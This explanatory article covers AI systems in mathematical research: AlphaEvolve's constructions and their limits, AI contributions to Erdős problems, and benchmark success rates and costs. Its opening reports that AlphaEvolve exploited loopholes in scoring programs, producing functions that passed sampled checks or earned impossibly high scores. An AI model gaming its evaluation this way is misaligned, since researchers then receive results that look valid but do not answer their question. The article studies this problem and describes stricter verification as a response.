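AlphaEvolve raises the score whether or not the score measures what the person wants. Suppose a function must never fall below zero, and the scoring program checks 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that dips below zero only between those points would pass. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited several loopholes, including this kind.

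The first problem the researchers tried involved the integral of a function multiplied by a shifted copy of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integral numerically. It kept finding highly irregular functions for which the estimate was badly wrong, and these received impossibly high scores. The researchers now think they should have limited the search to step functions, which are constant on a fixed number of equal intervals, because that restriction worked well on related problems.

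More careful checks often take longer. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast scoring program that used approximate decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. For kissing numbers, they accepted a total overlap between spheres below about 10^−20, small enough for a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, which describes later uses of AlphaEvolve in theoretical computer science, also requires either a computer-verifiable proof or an expert's check.

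A correct score can still be misleading about a general question. When researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for sets of numbers with few distinct sums and products, its examples seemed to beat a known bound for primes near one billion. Further analysis showed that the advantage arose because the examples were small and would disappear as the sets grew.

The scoring program must also reward partial progress. In a problem about touching cylinders, counting the touching cylinders would have given the search little guidance, because a near miss would score no better than a distant one. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better. The people who write the scoring program therefore help guide the search by deciding which failed attempts count as close to a solution.

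### What expert advice changed

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem. Several paired experiments support this claim, but the researchers did not run a controlled comparison across all 67 problems.

On the discrepancy problem, AlphaEvolve reached a sequence of length 200 without advice before its progress slowed. The researchers then suggested trying functions that are at least roughly multiplicative, meaning the value at nm is the value at n times the value at m. With this advice, it reached 380 in the same amount of time. On another problem, about sets of integers whose differences cover every number up to some limit, AlphaEvolve could not beat the existing bound of 2.6571 on its own. It reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a known family of constructions called Singer difference sets.

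The most surprising hint was only that a better result was possible, without a method for reaching it. The researchers asked for small Nikodym sets in a plane over a finite number system with q elements, where q is the square of a prime. For every point in the plane, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through it. AlphaEvolve's sets at first left out only about q log q of the plane's q² points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result.

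Because knowing the target can help this much, reproducing an old record is easier than the original discovery, even if nobody reveals the construction. Systems that try to match AlphaEvolve's published results may have the same advantage.

Estimates of the human effort vary. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Both can be true, since an expert might write a first version in an afternoon and then revise it many times after seeing AlphaEvolve's results.

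### Records that other methods overtook

One of AlphaEvolve's larger improvements concerned sums and differences of sets. For a set U of non-negative integers that includes zero, let U + U be the set of all sums of two elements and U − U the set of all differences. The aim is to find a set with many more differences than sums. Provided that U − U is not too large, each set gives a lower bound on a constant:

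1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max U + 1).

For U = {0, 1, 3}, the sums are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the differences are the seven integers from −3 to 3. The bound is therefore 1 + log(7/6) / log 7, or about 1.079. Mathematicians had reached 1.14465 with much larger sets. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 integers that gave 1.1479 and, after a longer run, a set of 54,265 integers that gave 1.1584.

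After DeepMind published this bound, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.173050 and Fan Zheng to 1.173077. According to Georgiev and colleagues, Gerbicz and Zheng used methods closer to the constructions people had used before AlphaEvolve. Gerbicz's improvement of about 0.0147 was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's, which was about 0.0138. Known ideas could evidently have beaten the old record, so it more likely lasted because it had received little attention than because it was hard to beat.

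Another announced improvement was smaller than it appeared. Novikov and colleagues lowered a bound for an uncertainty principle in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. But Georgiev and colleagues cite a prior bound of 0.32831 that used a different family of polynomials. With that family, AlphaEvolve reached 0.3216, still above an unpublished bound of 0.3102 by three mathematicians. Changing the family of polynomials lowered the bound far more than improving the search within the first family did.

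Records for packing circles have been broken repeatedly. Novikov and colleagues published rounded values, other researchers improved them in later decimal places, and another short AlphaEvolve run then beat the improved values. Georgiev and colleagues say that further progress on this problem depends largely on how much computation people use.

*CodeEvolve* reports that its open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. Under equal budgets, the system also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine. The comparison with AlphaEvolve shows that these results don't depend on Google's models. It doesn't show that the two systems are equally efficient, because it used published scores and didn't equalize budgets.

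### Conventional optimisation

Standard solvers did better than AlphaEvolve on some problems that suited them. One task is to write N! (the product of all whole numbers up to N) as a product of N factors while making the smallest factor as large as possible. Among 20 values of N for which AlphaEvolve improved on an existing program, it found the optimum for ten. Researchers later calculated all the optimal values with integer programming, a general technique for optimising whole-number quantities under constraints. For N = 450, the smallest factor was 133 with the earlier program and 134 with AlphaEvolve, while the optimum was 137. A SAT solver also produced the discrepancy sequence of length 1,160. AlphaEvolve was allowed to use such a solver but was not prompted to.

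On other problems, AlphaEvolve did better than people using conventional methods. One is to find how small the peak of a function's autocorrelation can be, where the autocorrelation measures how the function overlaps with a reflected and shifted copy of itself. The previous upper bound was 1.50992. The researchers told AlphaEvolve about an existing numerical method, and it developed search programs that reached 1.5032. Damek Davis then failed to improve on this with a range of optimisation methods. The best functions look highly irregular, which may explain why ordinary methods struggle to find them.

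On a related problem, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. When the researchers ran AlphaEvolve again, it also used gradient-based methods. With refinements of its own and a step function of 50,000 parts, it reached 0.961. Georgiev and colleagues expect even more parts to raise the bound further, so some of that gain may have come from the larger number of parts.

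### What the language model adds

An optimiser adjusts the numbers in a problem that someone has already set up. The language model in AlphaEvolve can also change the method, for example by switching from random adjustments to gradient-based ones or by adding a penalty that favours whole numbers. A specialist in numerical methods could do the same for one problem. Part of AlphaEvolve's advantage is that it can apply this human-level reasoning to dozens of problems, with limited supervision on each.

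The model also recognises known mathematics. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result in analysis, AlphaEvolve proposed the correct bell-shaped function within two rounds. A conventional optimiser would have produced a long list of numbers approximating that function, leaving a person to identify it. The model probably recalled the answer, because the inequality is famous.

AlphaEvolve's performance on another solved problem, the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, supports this reading. The model did not seem to connect the scoring program with the literature, and AlphaEvolve did far worse than on the previous problem because it had to find the answer instead of retrieving it. Its search reached a lower bound of 1.5080, and further hints raised this to about 1.533, while the true value is about 1.5675.

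Comparisons between models suggest that the required ability varies by problem. On the autocorrelation problem with the bound of 1.5032, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was still the cheapest way to beat the old bound, with a total model cost of a few dollars. This is what one would expect if search explains the result. On Nikodym sets, however, the cheaper model did not find the most elaborate constructions. A stronger model may have been necessary there, but the researchers do not say how many attempts they gave the cheaper one.

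These results offer little evidence of superhuman understanding. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve does best at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. Their experience with Nikodym sets in three dimensions fits this view. AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction built from complicated surfaces, and the researchers found a better one using simpler surfaces and a probabilistic argument.

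They also suggest that mathematicians could use such systems to measure difficulty, labelling a problem "AlphaEvolve-hard" if this kind of search fails on it. The label would be more informative than the problem's age because it would record a known amount of effort. But it would measure difficulty for only one method. The discrepancy problem would have received the label in these experiments, although a SAT solver had already found the best possible sequence.

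## Erdős problems: finding old answers and proving neglected conjectures

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose answers a program can score, but many of the problems Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind require a proof. He posed them in more than 1,000 papers and many letters, sometimes offering a prize of between $10 and several thousand dollars.

Thomas Bloom began his online catalogue of Erdős problems in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he built it for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the site had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, before OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October 2026.

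### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Bloom marks a problem as open on his site, Erdős Problems, when he knows of no solution, and a disclaimer there warns that the literature may already contain a full or partial one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) quote a definition in which "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has tried to solve the problem.

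The problems vary widely in difficulty. Some, like problem 90 on unit distances, had occupied leading mathematicians for decades, while others were passing questions in papers on other topics. Erdős also worded some of them carelessly, so the literal question is far easier than the one he probably meant.

Solving a minor Erdős problem brings little reward. In *Scientific American*'s "Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?", Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says that most of these problems are isolated questions whose solutions need not have broader implications. A solution may never appear in a journal, and if it does, other mathematicians rarely cite it.

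Bloom hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the surge of AI-assisted work, he changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, though people had solved some of them years earlier.

### Finding published answers

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He had usually found solutions to such problems by searching Google for long enough. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

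Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". In a post he later deleted, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he hadn't known about (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*).

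Terence Tao later started a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems that separates new proofs from rediscoveries. Based on this list, Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved, mostly by searching the literature. This search takes some mathematical skill, since the paper that answers a question may use different vocabulary and never mention Erdős. A specialist could recognise the match on seeing the paper, but no specialist has read all the literature in which it might appear.

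Problem 1089 shows how hard it can be to tell retrieval from reasoning. It concerns g, the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. Erdős asked whether g divided by d^(n−1) approaches a limit as d grows.

For n = 3, we need the largest set of points with only two distances. Take all the points with d + 1 coordinates in which two coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0. Their coordinates add up to 2, so they lie in a flat space of dimension d. Two of these points are √2 apart if they have a 1 in the same position, and 2 apart if they don't. There are d(d + 1)/2 such points, which in three dimensions are the six corners of an octahedron. A set with only two distances in d dimensions has at most (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 points, by a theorem that Bannai, Bannai and Stanton published in 1983. Either number divided by d² approaches 1/2 as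 d grows, so the limit is 1/2. For general n it is 1/(n − 1)!.

Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, produced this argument in December 2025. People who later checked the literature found that Bannai and Bannai had already settled the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked it. Scientific American credits Gemini with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues, who ran the experiment, say that their human experts found it. According to its log, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, although it cited the 1983 sequel many times. Feng and colleagues classify the result as an independent rediscovery, but also as a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism, in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution.

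### From a prompt to a checked proof

Hobbyists and students using public chatbots produced most of the early new proofs. Two of the most active were Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left university before finishing his degree. In December 2025 they began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They found that it made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price then pasted each proposed proof into a new conversation, asked the model to check it, and repeated this until the proof seemed sound.

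Price says he lacks the training to verify the proofs himself, so the final check came from experts or from a Lean tool such as Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic. Aristotle tries to turn an informal argument into a formal proof, and it can repair the argument along the way. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports a mistake in ChatGPT's proof that went unnoticed until Aristotle had finished formalising the proof. ChatGPT had defined a map that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs, but it didn't. Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics revealed that Aristotle had replaced the map with one that worked.

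Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether it is new. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model, number 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman, which predated the question, already implied the answer. Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature took their experts more work than checking the proofs.

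### Problem 397

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients. Write C(2m, m) for the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these numbers equal, using different values of m throughout. One solution is

C(6,3) × C(8,4) × C(100,50) = C(4,2) × C(12,6) × C(98,49).

The first two factors on the left multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400, and the first two on the right to 6 × 924 = 5,544, which is 3.96 times as large. C(100,50) on the left is exactly 3.96 times C(98,49) on the right, so the two sides are equal.

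This solution belongs to an infinite family. For every k ≥ 3, the values k, 2k − 2 and 2(2k − 1)² on one side and k − 1, 2k and 2(2k − 1)² − 1 on the other give equal products. Checking this requires only the fact that moving from m − 1 to m multiplies the coefficient by 4 − 2/m.

Aletheia found this family in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found it independently. Someone then recognised the problem as the question from China's 2012 olympiad selection test. One person on a forum for such problems had called it "too easy". Feng and colleagues concluded that solving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality". They found no sign in Aletheia's log that it had looked up the solution, but they couldn't rule out that the model had seen it in training. Either way, the result is weak evidence of the model's ability, since the test was meant for school students.

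### Problem 728

Problem 728 had no known solution, although the methods for solving it existed. The problem is to determine when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and how large the gap k = a + b − n can be. With n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, the gap is 2, and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! because 7,257,600 is 12 times 604,800. With n = 8, a = 6 and b = 4, the gap is again 2, but the division leaves a remainder.

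The problem as originally stated was vague, and some readings allowed easy answers with very large a and b. On 4 January 2026 Barreto posted a proof of one version. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced the informal argument, and Aristotle had formalised it. Other users agreed that this was only a partial result, because Erdős had probably meant a version that keeps a and b well below n. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It produced an extension, and Aristotle completed the formal proof on 6 January.

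*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the argument. Setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k turns the problem into finding m for which C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where k grows in proportion to log m. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 12 in base 3, and 12 + 12 = 101 involves two carries, so C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 3 twice.

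A digit of at least p/2 always causes a carry, and in a typical m, between a third and a half of the digits are that large. Most values of m therefore produce many carries. The argument can still fail if one of the numbers m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. Large primes cause no trouble. For small primes, the proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that produce too few carries or for which one of those numbers is divisible by such a high power. These values don't fill the whole range, so at least one suitable m exists.

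In a 2015 paper on closely related questions, Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits in the same way, but for a fixed k and a simpler divisor. Forum members asked him about the new proof, and he replied on 11 January that he could get a similar result by modifying his own argument. He then wrote up a slightly stronger result. Another forum user, KoishiChan, searched for an earlier solution and found none.

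Tao judged that the AI tools had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" but cautioned that the result was more about speed than difficulty, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Barreto stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human work. The proof is a clear example of human-level reasoning, since an expert could make the same argument within days, though Pomerance had the advantage of knowing that a proof existed.

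### Problem 281

Erdős and Graham posed problem 281 in 1980. It concerns an infinite list of whole numbers, called moduli, with one remainder chosen for each. A whole number is covered if it leaves the chosen remainder when divided by at least one modulus. Suppose the uncovered numbers make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers, whatever remainders are chosen. The problem asks whether, for any given positive share, some finite part of the list must leave less than that share uncovered for every choice of remainders.

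When the moduli are the primes, the answer is yes. The primes 2, 3 and 5 leave 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of all numbers uncovered whatever the remainders, and the product falls toward zero as more primes are added. With other moduli, the remainders can matter. For moduli 2 and 4, the remainders 0 and 0 cover half of all numbers, while 0 and 1 cover three quarters.

In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to obtain a proof that uses ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. If the answer were no, then for some share ε, every finite part of the list would have remainders that leave at least ε uncovered. These choices could be combined into a single infinite list of remainders with the same property at every finite stage. By the ergodic theorem, after a suitable shift, the whole infinite list would also leave at least ε uncovered, which contradicts the problem's assumption.

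KoishiChan soon found a shorter proof using older results. In the 1960s C. A. Rogers proved that choosing the remainder 0 for every modulus covers the smallest share of numbers, as it does for 2 and 4. So only that case needs checking, and Harold Davenport and Erdős had already published the result needed for it in 1936. Erdős seems not to have known Rogers's theorem when he posed the problem. Wikipedia's *Rogers sieving theorem* describes it as a folk theorem that was poorly documented in the published literature for many years.

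Tao had called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. He moved it to a different section of his list after the older route to the result emerged, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that he still considered the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones. That difference is evidence against copying, but weaker evidence of exceptional ability, because the proof uses standard tools, though not ones that Erdős and Graham usually used. An expert in ergodic theory could probably have found it, but would have needed a reason to look at a minor problem about remainders.

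### Problem 1196 and a different first step

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another. For instance, {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive. Mathematicians measure such a set A by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members:

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a).

For {2, 5, 9, 21} the sum is about 0.91. Erdős conjectured that the set of all primes has the largest sum, about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in 2022. Problem 1196, which Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed in the 1960s, concerns primitive sets whose members are all large. They conjectured that the largest possible sum approaches 1 as the smallest allowed member grows. The limit can't be lower than 1, because the sum for the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors approaches 1 as k increases. The best upper bound on the limit, also by Lichtman, was about 1.399.

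In April 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, without knowing its history. The model wrote a proof that the sum is at most 1 plus a constant divided by log x, where x is the smallest allowed member. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a cleaned-up version of the proof and several further results.

The proof uses a random walk that moves from a number to one of its divisors. From n, the walk divides by q with probability Λ(q)/log n. Here Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise. These probabilities add up to 1. From 12, for example, the walk can do the following:

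- divide by 2 and reach 6, with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.28
- divide by 4 and reach 3, with the same probability
- divide by 3 and reach 4, with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.44.

Each number on such a path divides the one before it, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. We can picture a fluid flowing down all these paths at once, with an amount 1/(n log n) leaving each number n. Almost exactly the same amount arrives at n from its multiples. No fluid passes through two members of the set A, so the total flow through the set is f(A), apart from a small error. All of this fluid eventually flows below x, and the total crossing x is 1 plus a small error, so f(A) can be at most slightly more than 1.

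Much of the earlier work, going back to a 1935 paper by Erdős, in effect used a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. That method also applies to a wider class of sets than the primitive ones, and for this class the conjectured bound of 1 is wrong by a factor of about 1.78. Using it to prove the bound of 1 for primitive sets therefore required a further idea. Alexeev and colleagues suggest in retrospect that this is why choosing a walk other than this one helps.

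In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that the people who had tried the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thought the problem was perhaps easier than expected and that some mental block had held people back. The identity ∑_{q|n} Λ(q) = log n was already well known, but nobody had thought to use it on this problem.

Experts still had to do a good deal of work on the result. Lichtman described the model's raw proof as "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened it. The company Math Inc. then formalised a version in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, reports a separate formal proof with 44 lemmas and theorems.

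### Neglect, retrieval and reasoning

Most of these problems were still open because they had been neglected. Feng and colleagues concluded this about the problems they resolved in a trial on 700 open ones, and thought the right expert could easily have solved any of them. They also noted that mathematicians rarely publish a result and then learn that it was already known, but that this happened repeatedly with AI solutions to Erdős problems. They thought this happened because the solutions were so simple that nobody would have paid them much attention if a person had found them.

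Retrieval completely explains how the models found an answer to problem 339, and may explain 397 and 1089. It is a less plausible explanation for 728, where the model adapted known methods to a question that apparently had no published answer, and for 281, where it took a different route from the older literature. Human-level reasoning at scale is consistent with both results. Each proof uses standard tools and is short enough for a specialist to check, but few specialists would work through hundreds of unrelated minor problems to find the ones those tools can solve.

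Neglect is a less likely reason that problem 1196 stayed open, since Lichtman, who held the best bound, had tried to prove the conjecture and got stuck. The new method also gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, and another autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro used it to settle problem 1217, a related conjecture about long chains of divisors. So far the method has not been enough to solve problem 143, which extends the question to real numbers that only approximately divide one another.

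Superhuman understanding is a more plausible explanation here than in the other cases, because the proof depended on an idea that the experts had missed. But they understood the idea quickly once they saw it, and its ingredients were familiar. Tao's description suggests that mathematicians could have found the connection but missed it because of a shared habit. If that is right, the problem stayed open for decades partly because human attempts were so similar, and a solver with a different first step could succeed without being a better mathematician.

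It is also unclear how much of the idea's wider value the model recognised. GPT-5.4 Pro assisted with the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, but people supplied important parts of it, including the choice of walk. Price's success with a single prompt is weak evidence of reliability, because he routinely gave the model Erdős problems to see what it would produce.

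## Success rates when every attempt is counted

A single success like Price's with problem 1196 shows that a model can solve such a problem, but not how often it does so or how much the failures cost. Tao (2026) makes this criticism of most public evidence about AI and research mathematics in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians.

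Tao objects that developers leave out their failures and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computation they used or how much mathematicians guided the system. Parts of a solution may also exist in the literature the model learned from. Adamczewski and Bloom add that developers rarely test different models on the same problems, which makes it hard to tell when an ability first appeared.

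A longer list of announcements doesn't resolve these objections. The survey *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tabulates 50 AI results on open problems, 14 of them explicitly related to Erdős. It treats them as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven made an early effort to count failures as well as successes, in a public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the success rates in the database were 1% to 2%, and that the successes were mostly on easier problems.

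### A trial on 700 problems

In December 2025 Feng and colleagues gave DeepMind's agent Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The team had too few experts to read 700 answers, so a language model inside Aletheia checked them first and marked 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians then assessed those.

| What happened to the answer | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia's own check did not pass it | 488 |
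| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Aletheia found a published solution | 5 |
| Aletheia found a correct argument, but people later found an earlier one | 3 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 3 |
| New solution to the whole problem | 2 |

Feng and colleagues count 13 answers out of 700, or 1.9%, as meaningfully correct (the sum of the last four rows). This rate overstates how often Aletheia proves open conjectures, because eight of the 13 problems already had answers in the literature. Of the five new solutions, only those to problems 652 and 1051 settled the whole problem, and the one to 652 follows immediately from published results. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

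The denominator is unsuitable too. The mathematicians did not assess the 488 answers that failed Aletheia's check, so some of those may be correct. Where the website's version of a problem was faulty, Aletheia never received the question that Erdős meant to ask. In problem 75, for instance, the mistake was in Erdős's own paper, and the website copied his wording accurately.

The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the researchers and outside experts looked further into the literature, not because anyone found errors in the mathematics. Aletheia's own check was also unreliable, since more than two thirds of the gradable answers it passed were fundamentally flawed.

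### Proof search in Lean

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, so experts don't have to check each argument. The team ran it on all 353 statements from Erdős problems that contributors had by then translated into Lean for Formal Conjectures, an open library. The system resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

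Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, explains how the system searches. It keeps a shared collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but contain gaps. It then repeats these steps:

1. It selects a sketch, favouring those with high ratings.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, revises the sketch over several rounds, using the error messages from Lean.
3. The model can send a single gap to AlphaProof, a specialised program that searches through possible Lean steps. The system saves the result so that it can use it in other sketches.
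4. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players.

The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes a final check.

FunSearch could score a cap set by counting its points, but no similar measure shows how close a partial proof is to completion. Lean can check the finished parts, but the remaining gap may be easy or impossible to fill. AlphaProof Nexus therefore relies on a language model to judge which proof sketches deserve more work.

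Tsoukalas and colleagues call the solutions autonomous, which describes the search for each proof, but people contributed before and after the search. Aarhus University says one of its mathematicians, Gergely Bérczi, identified suitable problems for the system and validated its solutions.

The nine statements come from seven problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others. The system unambiguously resolved four of the seven (26, 125, 152 and 846). For problem 741, the answer depends on the meaning of "density". The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138, so both remain open. The success rate of nine out of 353, or 2.5%, therefore applies to statements and is a poor measure of how often the system solves a whole problem.

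A formal statement can also fail to express the intended mathematics. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Conjectures* that contributors to the library have corrected 291 such statements. They also selected 100 open statements as a fixed test. AlphaProof Nexus and two other systems solved none of them on a modest budget. People and AI systems have since settled 14 of the 100, and three more turned out to have answers already in the literature.

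### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, partly because its problems are so uneven. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 conjectures in advance from the problems still open. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The choice reflects his tastes; for example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

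Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access, but could use Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. A separate program, Comparator, checked that the submission proved exactly the original statement and added no assumptions.

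These rules answer most of Tao's objections. The number of failures, the budget and the amount of human guidance are all known, and no complete solution existed for a model to copy. Results under these rules may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model might find a correct argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that Lean's library still lacks.

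A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247, giving it a score of 2 out of 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom tracked the cost of its attempts using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which are about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had therefore actually cost $545 to $572. To correct for this, they counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1.

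### Repeated successes and failures

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or different tools. These attempts were less systematic, so they don't count toward the benchmark score. The table combines them with the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
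| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

The results on problems 74 and 126 are hard to attribute to luck. If Astra had an even chance of solving problem 74 on each attempt, it would succeed in all six attempts only 1.6% of the time. Its six disproofs use three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also use three, although Adamczewski and Bloom stress that this is a first impression. A model that had found one idea by luck, or was repeating one forgotten proof, would be unlikely to reach the same answer in three ways. The two disproofs of problem 1, by contrast, appear to be essentially the same.

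Astra's ability was also narrow. It succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table (7%), but all 14 successes were on five conjectures, and ten were on just two. The researchers tried each of the other 56 conjectures two to five times without success. Astra may still be able to solve some of these, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

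The cost of a solution depends heavily on which attempts are counted. In the benchmark itself, 68 attempts at $300 each come to about $20,400, or roughly $10,000 for each of the two solutions. Across all the attempts, the researchers used more than $220,000 of computation to solve five conjectures, or over $44,000 each. The 14 successful attempts together cost only about $4,600, so reporting them alone would make the work look nearly 50 times cheaper than it was.

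### The disproof of problem 1

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The goal is to find how small the largest member, N, can be in such a set with n members. Powers of two work. For example, the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have the sums 0 to 15. The 16 subsets of {3, 5, 6, 7} also have different sums, and the largest member is 7 instead of 8.

A set of n numbers has 2^n subsets, whose sums all lie between 0 and nN. If the sums are all different, 2^n is at most nN + 1, so N must be at least about 2^n/n. Erdős and Moser improved this bound to a constant times 2^n/√n. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. He later called this "perhaps my first serious problem".

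The fraction N/2^n is 1/2 for the powers of two and 7/16 for {3, 5, 6, 7}. The best previous construction, by Tom Bohman, had reduced it to 0.22002. Astra proved that it can be made as small as one likes. For every ε > 0, there are sets with

N ≤ ε 2^n,

so no fixed fraction works and the conjecture is false.

Linear algebra might help because the problem can be restated as an equation with coefficients. If two different subsets have the same sum, numbers found only in the first can be given a coefficient of 1, those found only in the second −1, and all others 0. The numbers multiplied by their coefficients then add up to zero. The task is therefore to find a list of whole numbers for which coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 give a total of zero only when they are all 0.

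Astra constructs larger and larger square matrices of fractions whose determinants approach zero. These matrices have properties that allow Astra to turn them into sets whose subsets all have different sums. Bloom found it more natural to describe the proof in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof does not establish how large n must be for a given ε, so it does not provide a record-breaking set that a program could check. Bloom thinks a little more work could probably determine how large n must be.

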